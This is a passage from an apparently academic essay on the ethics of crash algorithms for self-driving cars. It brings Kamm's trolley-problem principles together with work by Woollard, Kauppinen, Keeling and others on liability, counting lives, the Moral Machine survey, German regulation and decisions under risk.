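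Comparing a crash to a shortage of medicine doesn't help answer that question. Kamm thinks a lone person in a trolley's path may push it onto a track where it will kill five, but may not stop it with a bomb that would kill five. Five people die either way, so what he may do depends partly on how he would kill them. When a drug is scarce, the number of people saved can decide who gets it, and the question of how someone may kill doesn't arise.

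In the remaining kind, which includes Woollard's hospital case, the car can avoid killing a pedestrian only by failing to get its passenger to hospital in time. This is the least like a shortage of the three kinds, because the passenger needs aid while the pedestrian needs only for the car not to kill them. It still looks the most medical, since it involves a patient, a hospital and not enough time.

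### Treatments that kill

A closer medical parallel to that crash is Foot's gas, which would save five patients but kill an otherwise healthy bystander. Kamm's 2016 essay compares that case, in which she and Foot both object to using the gas, with three variations:

- The gas is harmless, but once the five recover and breathe normally, their breath moves germs that were safely shut away, and the germs kill one person. Kamm thought that using the gas was permissible here, because the death results from the five being alive and not from the means of saving them.
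- Six people lie in cramped quarters. If the five recover, their chests will expand and press on the sixth person until he can't breathe. Kamm leaves it open whether saving them is permissible.
- The gas is harmless in itself, but releasing it moves the germs, which kill one person. Kamm suspects that using the gas is permissible.

The last case is awkward for her original principle, since the means of saving the five moves the germs. She considers a revised principle that depends instead on whether the harm comes through something already in the surroundings. Under that principle, a treatment that stirs up germs would be easier to justify than one that is itself poisonous. A car that runs over a pedestrian on the way to hospital is like the poisonous treatment, because the vehicle that serves the patient also kills the pedestrian. So the revision would not justify the ambulance program.

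### Whether the distinction applies to machines

All of this assumes that a car harms people in the same morally important sense as a driver does. Woollard points out that constraints against harming protect us from other agents. Lightning is not an agent, so it infringes nobody's rights. If a self-driving car were morally like lightning, the pedestrian would have no special claim against it. Everyone in a crash would just need to be spared a misfortune, and the second premise would be true after all.

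Woollard discusses a version of this challenge by Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves, who think autonomous machines are closer to natural disasters than to human agents because machines lack the conscious beliefs and desires needed to act for a reason. In their view, what machines do can be morally assessed only by whether the results are good or bad. Yet they do not immediately conclude that people should build machines to maximize good results. They find it hard to see why designing and deploying a machine that will kill someone would be less wrong than killing her oneself.

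People can also do harm through an object without moving. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man on a train that is taking him to rescue five people. The man sees a person on the track and could pull a cord to stop the train, but he lets it continue for the sake of the five. Quinn thought this counts as harming, because the man controls the train and intends it to continue. Woollard doubts that control and intention are what matter. A motorist who is too frightened to swerve out of a skid does not intend to hit anyone, but we still treat what the car does as something the motorist does. She thinks this partly reflects a settled practice of identifying drivers with their cars.

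No such practice exists yet for self-driving cars, and Woollard thinks there may be no single correct way to understand their behavior. People might decide to treat an owner or a manufacturer as doing what the car does, or to treat the car itself as an agent for this purpose. She does not think they should decide that the constraint against harming does not apply, since a car could then run over the trapped pedestrian.

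Kamm could make a similar reply based on her account of why the constraint exists. In her interview with Voorhoeve, she bases it on the status of potential victims and rejects the idea that it is mainly about the agent and what he will have done. If it were permissible to kill one person to stop the killing of five, she says, nobody would have the status of a highly inviolable being, including the five. A rule that allowed cars to run over pedestrians for the sake of their passengers would seem to lower everyone's status in the same way, whether or not a car is an agent. Kamm does not make this argument about cars in the interview, but it explains why the constraint could still apply without a driver.

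Woollard's challenge has more force against the permission to let people die. A human driver may refuse to risk her own body to save strangers, and on Woollard's account she needs that permission for her body to be truly hers. An empty car has no such claim to its own body. Woollard discusses Keeling's case of a motorcyclist skidding toward a crowd. The car can brake and let the crowd die, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him but saving the crowd. Keeling thinks that requiring the car to intervene would be too demanding. Woollard leaves aside whether killing the motorcyclist is permissible, but asks for whom the requirement would be too demanding if it were. She thinks regulators could require such cars to intervene as a condition of being allowed on the road, if people generally agreed that intervening was permissible, the law protected owners and programmers, and the engineering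 was manageable.

If she is right, an empty car that can save people without harming anyone is in much the same position as a doctor with a drug to give away, since helping would require no self-sacrifice in either case. A passenger changes that, because the car would be carrying them into danger for other people's benefit without their choosing to make a sacrifice. Woollard thinks passengers need protection from this.

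### Whether the intuitions deserve weight

Königs (2022), in *Of Trolleys and Self-Driving Cars*, distinguishes optimistic solutions to the trolley problem, on which our differing reactions to the cases respond to something morally important, from pessimistic solutions, on which they do not. An optimistic solution would tell us something about how cars should behave, but he thinks one is hard to find. He considers pessimism more plausible and concludes that people working on machine ethics should discount intuitions about particular cases and rely on more general judgments.

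Kamm shares some of his caution. She told Voorhoeve that intuitive judgments can be wrong and that agreement between cultures, or even among young children, does not show that they are right. Almost everyone makes the same mistakes about probability, for example. She wants a principle that explains the judgments and expresses a morally significant idea, and she accepts that we might have to give up the judgments if we find no such idea. Looking back, she asked "What does this amount to?" about her own attempt to explain why it matters whether a death results from the good achieved or from the means to it.

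But she thinks general principles also go wrong if nobody tests them on cases. In one example about scarce organs, she first judged that a doctor should not get a transplant ahead of a janitor merely because the doctor would go on to save five other people. This seemed to support a general ban on treating people as mere means. She then imagined two patients on one side of a river and five more on the other. A transplant would make one of the two strong enough to carry the remaining organs across. Kamm thought it permissible to favor that patient because she would help distribute the scarce resource itself. She concluded that the simple ban could not explain both judgments.

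Königs's doubts are strongest when applied to Kamm's subtlest distinctions. Few people have firm intuitions about whether gas or breath may move the germs, and Kamm's own uncertainty about her principle suggests that building it into a car would be rash. The objection to the ambulance that never stops is less vulnerable because it does not depend on a delicate contrast between cases. Many people would accept the general judgment that needing to reach hospital does not entitle anyone to run over a person trapped in the road.

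## Choosing whom a car will hit

A programmer who rules out the ambulance that never stops still has most of the work to do. A car's crash algorithm is the part of its design that determines who is harmed when a collision is unavoidable. It doesn't have to be written as a moral rule. Hübner and White point out in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* that the car will react in some way even if its makers never considered whom it should hit.

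Kamm is reported to have drawn only one conclusion about real crashes, which is that people's responsibility for the danger may matter. The implications of her work for numbers, personal features and risk are reconstructed from her writings on other subjects.

### Steering toward fewer people

Counting lives is most plausible when a car comes over a hill and must hit either one person or five. Kamm's balancing argument would support sparing the five. Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, agrees about such cases, although he rejects harm minimization as a general rule. He thinks a driver who must run over either one innocent person or three should steer toward the one, because that infringes fewer equally strong rights. He also accepts a form of limited aggregation, under which a driver should not risk permanently damaging a cyclist's arm to avoid a rock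 slide that would destroy a thousand empty parked cars.

Scharding (2020), in *Recognize Everyone’s Interests*, denies that numbers alone can justify steering toward the smaller group. In Scharding's view, killing people just because their group is smaller disrespects their humanity. Scharding compares four algorithms: kill fewer people, protect the passengers, show equal concern for everyone's survival, and recognize everyone's interests. Scharding defends the fourth, which will probably kill fewer people but not based on numbers alone. A lottery weighted by group size would fit that description.

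Kamm would accept part of this, as her bomb case shows. But if the car will run people over whichever way it goes, she can answer the charge of disrespect with her balancing argument. People who find that answer inadequate when a doctor allocates a drug will find it even less adequate here, because the car kills the person who is not favored.

The number of deaths matters less when the smaller group is safe until the car turns. Hübner and White would not let a car drive into a pedestrian on the sidewalk or a roadside café, even to reduce the number of deaths. Among people already involved in the crash, they would still have the car minimize harm. So a lot depends on who counts as involved, and they offer two definitions without choosing between them.

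Under one definition, which comes from Foot's distinction between negative and positive duties, people are uninvolved if the car would not affect them unless it took some new action. The other definition comes from Thomson's early work on what people can claim from one another. She imagines a trolley heading for five workmen who knew the track was dangerous and earned extra pay for it. On the other track is a picnicker whom the mayor invited there with a guarantee of safety. Thomson thought the picnicker had the stronger claim against the mayor, who should therefore let the five die. By analogy, café customers are uninvolved because they have not chosen to enter traffic and can reasonably expect to be safe.

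These definitions can conflict. A motorcyclist in the next lane is uninvolved under the first definition, because only a swerve would endanger him, but involved under the second, because he has chosen to ride in traffic. If the car is already skidding toward the café, the customers are involved under the first definition but uninvolved under the second.

Kamm's views do not match either definition. The person on the side track would be safe if nobody acted, yet her Principle of Permissible Harm allows the trolley to turn. This does not imply that a car may leave the road. In her Berkeley lecture, Kamm asks, as a further question, whether someone may redirect a trolley off the tracks onto a slope leading to a person far from any track. That person resembles the café customer more than the person on the side track does.

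Hübner and White also give a practical reason for fixed limits. Human drivers can more easily anticipate a car that never swerves into the next lane or enters certain areas than one that recalculates the best outcome each time.

### Responsibility for the danger

Nyholm says that Kamm and Kauppinen make virtually the same point about fault, that some people in a real crash may be more liable to harm than others. People are liable in this sense if their own conduct has weakened their complaint against being harmed, even if they do not deserve the harm. Kauppinen has turned this idea into a rule for distributing risk.

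Kauppinen starts with two cases. In the first, three students racing each other home from a party jump over a wall and land in front of a truck. The driver, Ricky, cannot brake in time, and she can avoid them only by steering onto the footpath, where Sven is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks it would be wrong to steer toward Sven. In the second, three marathon runners follow misleading signs off the course and jump over a barrier into the road, and a driver faces the same kind of choice. Kauppinen thinks this driver should steer toward the lone pedestrian, Ned.

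In each case, three people cause the danger, and one bystander could be exposed to it instead. The students could have known that they might create a danger, whereas the runners had good reason to think that the road was closed. On Kauppinen's account, someone is responsible for creating a risky situation if she acted voluntarily, was in a position to know that she might create it, and could have done something else without too great a burden. The students took a risk, and Kauppinen thinks it would be unfair for Sven to suffer for it.

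Hübner and White would presumably protect Ned as well as Sven, since both are pedestrians outside the traffic. Kamm's principle might support Kauppinen's view about Ned, because a car that turns away from three people kills him in much the way a turning trolley does. Her question about the slope would still need an answer.

Kauppinen holds that anyone who can shift a risk from a person who is not liable to a person who is liable must presumptively do so. This rule takes priority over minimizing harm, and that priority is easier to accept with three students than it would be with thirty. He allows that other considerations, such as averting a catastrophe, can override liability, but does not say how many lives that would take.

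A car would also have to work out who was liable. Kauppinen observes that people do this all the time. We resent a subway passenger who bumps into us because he isn't paying attention, but not one who has lost his balance. Kauppinen thinks that present and near-future cars cannot detect the cues people use quickly enough. Better software would solve only part of the problem, because a car could know that a marathon was taking place but might not know that a sign several streets away had misled the runners.

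An engineer might use lawbreaking as a substitute for fault, but that would count against the runners if crossing the barrier was illegal. Ignoring the law can also cause problems. In Pacific Standard's *Is the Trolley Problem Derailing the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars?*, the philosopher Pamela Robinson imagines a car that must hit one of two cyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet, in a place where helmets are compulsory. The car might hit the cyclist with the helmet to minimize harm. Robinson thinks there is some reason to do this in a single case, but if cars did it repeatedly, they would penalize people for following the law, and cyclists might stop wearing helmets.

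Liability can also count against the car's own passenger. Kauppinen imagines Jerry, whose well-maintained car goes out of control through freak circumstances. It will either hit Janey, who is sunbathing in a park, or crash into a ravine with Jerry inside. Jerry is not to blame, but he chose to use a machine that he knew might endanger someone, and Janey did nothing comparable. Kauppinen concludes that programmers should by default direct more of the risk toward users. Since Jerry is only slightly liable, the car could use a lottery weighted by responsibility instead of group size, perhaps with a four in five chance of endangering him and a one in five chance of endangering Janey.

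The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin argue that a user whose car crashes has done nothing different from other users and is simply unlucky. Kauppinen replies that this may show that Jerry is not blameworthy, but that people can be liable without being blameworthy. Woollard agrees that responsibility for risk matters but suspects that liability is more complicated. She thinks it matters that the driver of an ordinary car would count as killing the bystander. Whether Jerry would count as killing Janey depends on practices that do not exist yet, so the argument for putting more of the risk on him is less secure than the argument for protecting Sven.

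It would also be hard to sell. Nyholm reports surveys finding that people want other people's cars to minimize overall harm but their own to protect the person inside. In 2016, a Mercedes representative said the company's self-driving cars would always prioritize their owners. Kauppinen thinks we can reasonably expect more of users morally, since the rule would expose each of them to only a tiny chance of dying.

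If responsibility matters on the road, it might also matter in a hospital. Suppose two patients need the same liver, and one of them ruined his own by drinking. He arguably meets Kauppinen's three conditions, since he could have foreseen that someone might have to go without. But a doctor who gives the liver to the other patient fails to aid the drinker rather than harming him, so she doesn't need to show that he has lost a right against being harmed. She needs only a reason to prefer the other patient, and the fairness of making people bear the consequences of their choices may or may not provide one.

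### Age, disability and social usefulness

Kamm gives age some weight in allocating treatment. In the first volume of *Morality, Mortality* (1993), she treats the younger of two patients as needier, other things being equal, because he will have had less life if he dies. She is more reluctant to count disability. Her 2004 essay *Deciding Whom to Help, Health-Adjusted Life Years and Disabilities* argues that even if it is better not to have a disability, it does not follow that patients without one should come first for life-saving treatment. She also refused to put a doctor ahead of a janitor for a transplant on the basis of social usefulness.

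These views do not carry over directly to cars. Need can strengthen a claim to aid, but Kamm bases the constraint against harming on a status that people have whatever their age. On that view, a car heading for a child should not turn toward an old man who is otherwise safe. Age could matter, at most, when the car will kill someone either way. Her view of usefulness is easier to apply. A car should not spare a surgeon for the sake of her future patients. But Kamm's example of the patient who can carry organs across a river suggests a possible exception for someone who could treat others hurt in the same crash.

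Researchers at MIT set up a website, the Moral Machine, to ask the public about features like these. Visitors saw cartoon-like pictures of a self-driving car with two possible paths, each of which would kill someone, and chose which path the car should take. The victims differed in number, age and social standing, among other things, and some were crossing the road illegally. According to Pacific Standard, two million people in 200 countries took part. The team's main paper, *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), reports that the strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Nyholm notes that countries differed in how strongly people favored the young and in whether they thought lawbreaking should count against a pedestrian.

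German policy conflicts with the public's preference about age. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the federal transport ministry published twenty rules for automated driving. The ninth prohibits distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, though general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It also forbids sacrificing people who have no part in creating traffic risks, which is close to what Hübner and White propose.

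Parliament added the ban on weighing personal features to the Road Traffic Act in 2021. Section 1e requires a self-driving car's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority and, if a risk to life is unavoidable, not to weigh people by their personal features. This rules out favoring a toddler over a grandfather because of age. The section does not specify whether the system should count lives, which is the question that divides Kamm from Taurek.

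The survey's designers argue for taking public opinion into account because self-driving cars could save many lives, but only if people use them, and people may refuse to if the cars behave in ways they find unacceptable. This is a good reason to find out what people think but a weaker reason to do what they prefer, since a government may be able to win acceptance for a rule by explaining it. John Harris, a British philosopher, objects that society should settle matters of life and death through careful moral and legal deliberation, not gut reactions to cartoons. Robinson similarly worries that people will mistake surveys for ethics. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair continue the debate about regulation in their 2025 book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, whose subtitle includes the words "Why Your Opinion Matters".

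The survey is also a poor test of the principles that interest Kamm. Robinson points out that it lacked clear contrasting cases, like Foot's pairs, that might have made people doubt that saving more lives is always best. Hübner and White add that such pictures generally show people who are already on the road or stepping onto it. Someone who thinks a car must never mount the sidewalk would have had little chance to express that view.

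### When the outcomes are uncertain

In the cases so far, the victims were certain to die, but a real car would have to act on probabilities. Suppose one path would give one person a 50 percent risk of death, the other would give each of four people a 20 percent risk, and the people are otherwise alike.

| | Toward the one | Toward the four |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Largest risk to any individual | 50% | 20% |
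| Chance that at least one person dies, if the risks are independent | 50% | about 59% |

A car that minimizes expected deaths will endanger the one. Over a hundred such crashes, it would kill about 50 people instead of about 80. A car that minimizes the largest individual risk will endanger the four. That rule resembles the "Maximin" principle, which makes the worst position as good as possible. Leben draws this principle from John Rawls's political philosophy in *Ethics for Robots*.

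Ex ante agreement favors the first rule. If five people are equally likely to be in any of the five positions, each has a 10 percent risk of death when the car endangers the one and a 16 percent risk when it endangers the four. The second rule also has alarming results in larger groups. It would expose 10,000 people to a 1 percent risk each rather than one person to a 50 percent risk, although about 100 people would be expected to die instead of 0.5. But how a rule distributes risk may matter too. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) defends a principle of distributing risk fairly, alongside the aim of reducing deaths and injuries.

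It isn't clear what Kamm's approach to numbers would imply here. If we compare people's risks one pair at a time, the person facing a 50 percent risk of death has a stronger claim than any of the four facing 20 percent, so the car should endanger the four. Under limited aggregation, the four claims can together outweigh the one, because a 20 percent risk of death is surely serious enough to be relevant to a 50 percent risk. A third approach would treat death as the loss at stake for everyone and account for the probabilities separately. We can't choose among these approaches using her arguments about scarce drugs, because in those cases everyone who goes without the drug is certain to die.

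In 2016, Nyholm and his colleague Jilles Smids objected more generally that trolley cases are a poor guide to programming cars, because reasoning about risks is "categorically different from reasoning about known facts and certain outcomes".

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, replies using the standard model of decisions under risk. The car does not know which of several possible worlds is the actual one. In one world a pedestrian might step into the road, and in another she might not. Each action has an outcome in each world, and each outcome has a moral value. The best-known rule is to choose the action *a* with the highest expected value:

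EU(*a*) = Σ *cr*(ωᵢ) × *u*(*x*ᵢ)

Here *cr*(ωᵢ) is the probability the car assigns to world ωᵢ, and *u*(*x*ᵢ) is the value of what would happen in that world if the car did *a*. Keeling argues that trolley cases help to determine *u*, which we need to know before calculating expected value. The cases can show, for example, whether it matters that a car kills someone instead of letting him die.

In the example above, if each death has a value of −1, endangering the one person has an expected value of −0.5 and endangering the four has an expected value of −0.8. Now suppose that the one is on the sidewalk and the four are in the road ahead, and that we have concluded from trolley cases that killing a person who was safe is twice as bad as killing someone already in the car's path. The values become −1 and −0.8, so the car should stay on the road. The probabilities are the same, but the decision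 has changed because of a judgment we could have reached by thinking about cases in which the deaths are certain.

Keeling makes a similar reply to the complaint that trolley cases leave out fault. We cannot learn everything that matters from such cases, but what we do learn is still relevant. This is correct but incomplete, because how much one feature matters can depend on the others. On Kauppinen's view, the car should spare the larger of two equally innocent groups, but the three students' greater number is not enough reason to spare them.

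His reply about risk works less well for constraints of the kind Kamm defends. Doubling the badness of a death on the sidewalk protects the pedestrian when four people are at risk but not when ten are, since the expected deaths among ten would come to 2. A large enough group can outweigh any finite penalty, which is not supposed to happen with a side constraint. An infinite penalty would be no better, because every journey carries some risk of killing a pedestrian and the car could never drive. A designer who accepts the constraint therefore has to decide how likely a death must be before the constraint applies, and cannot get that figure from cases in which every death is certain.
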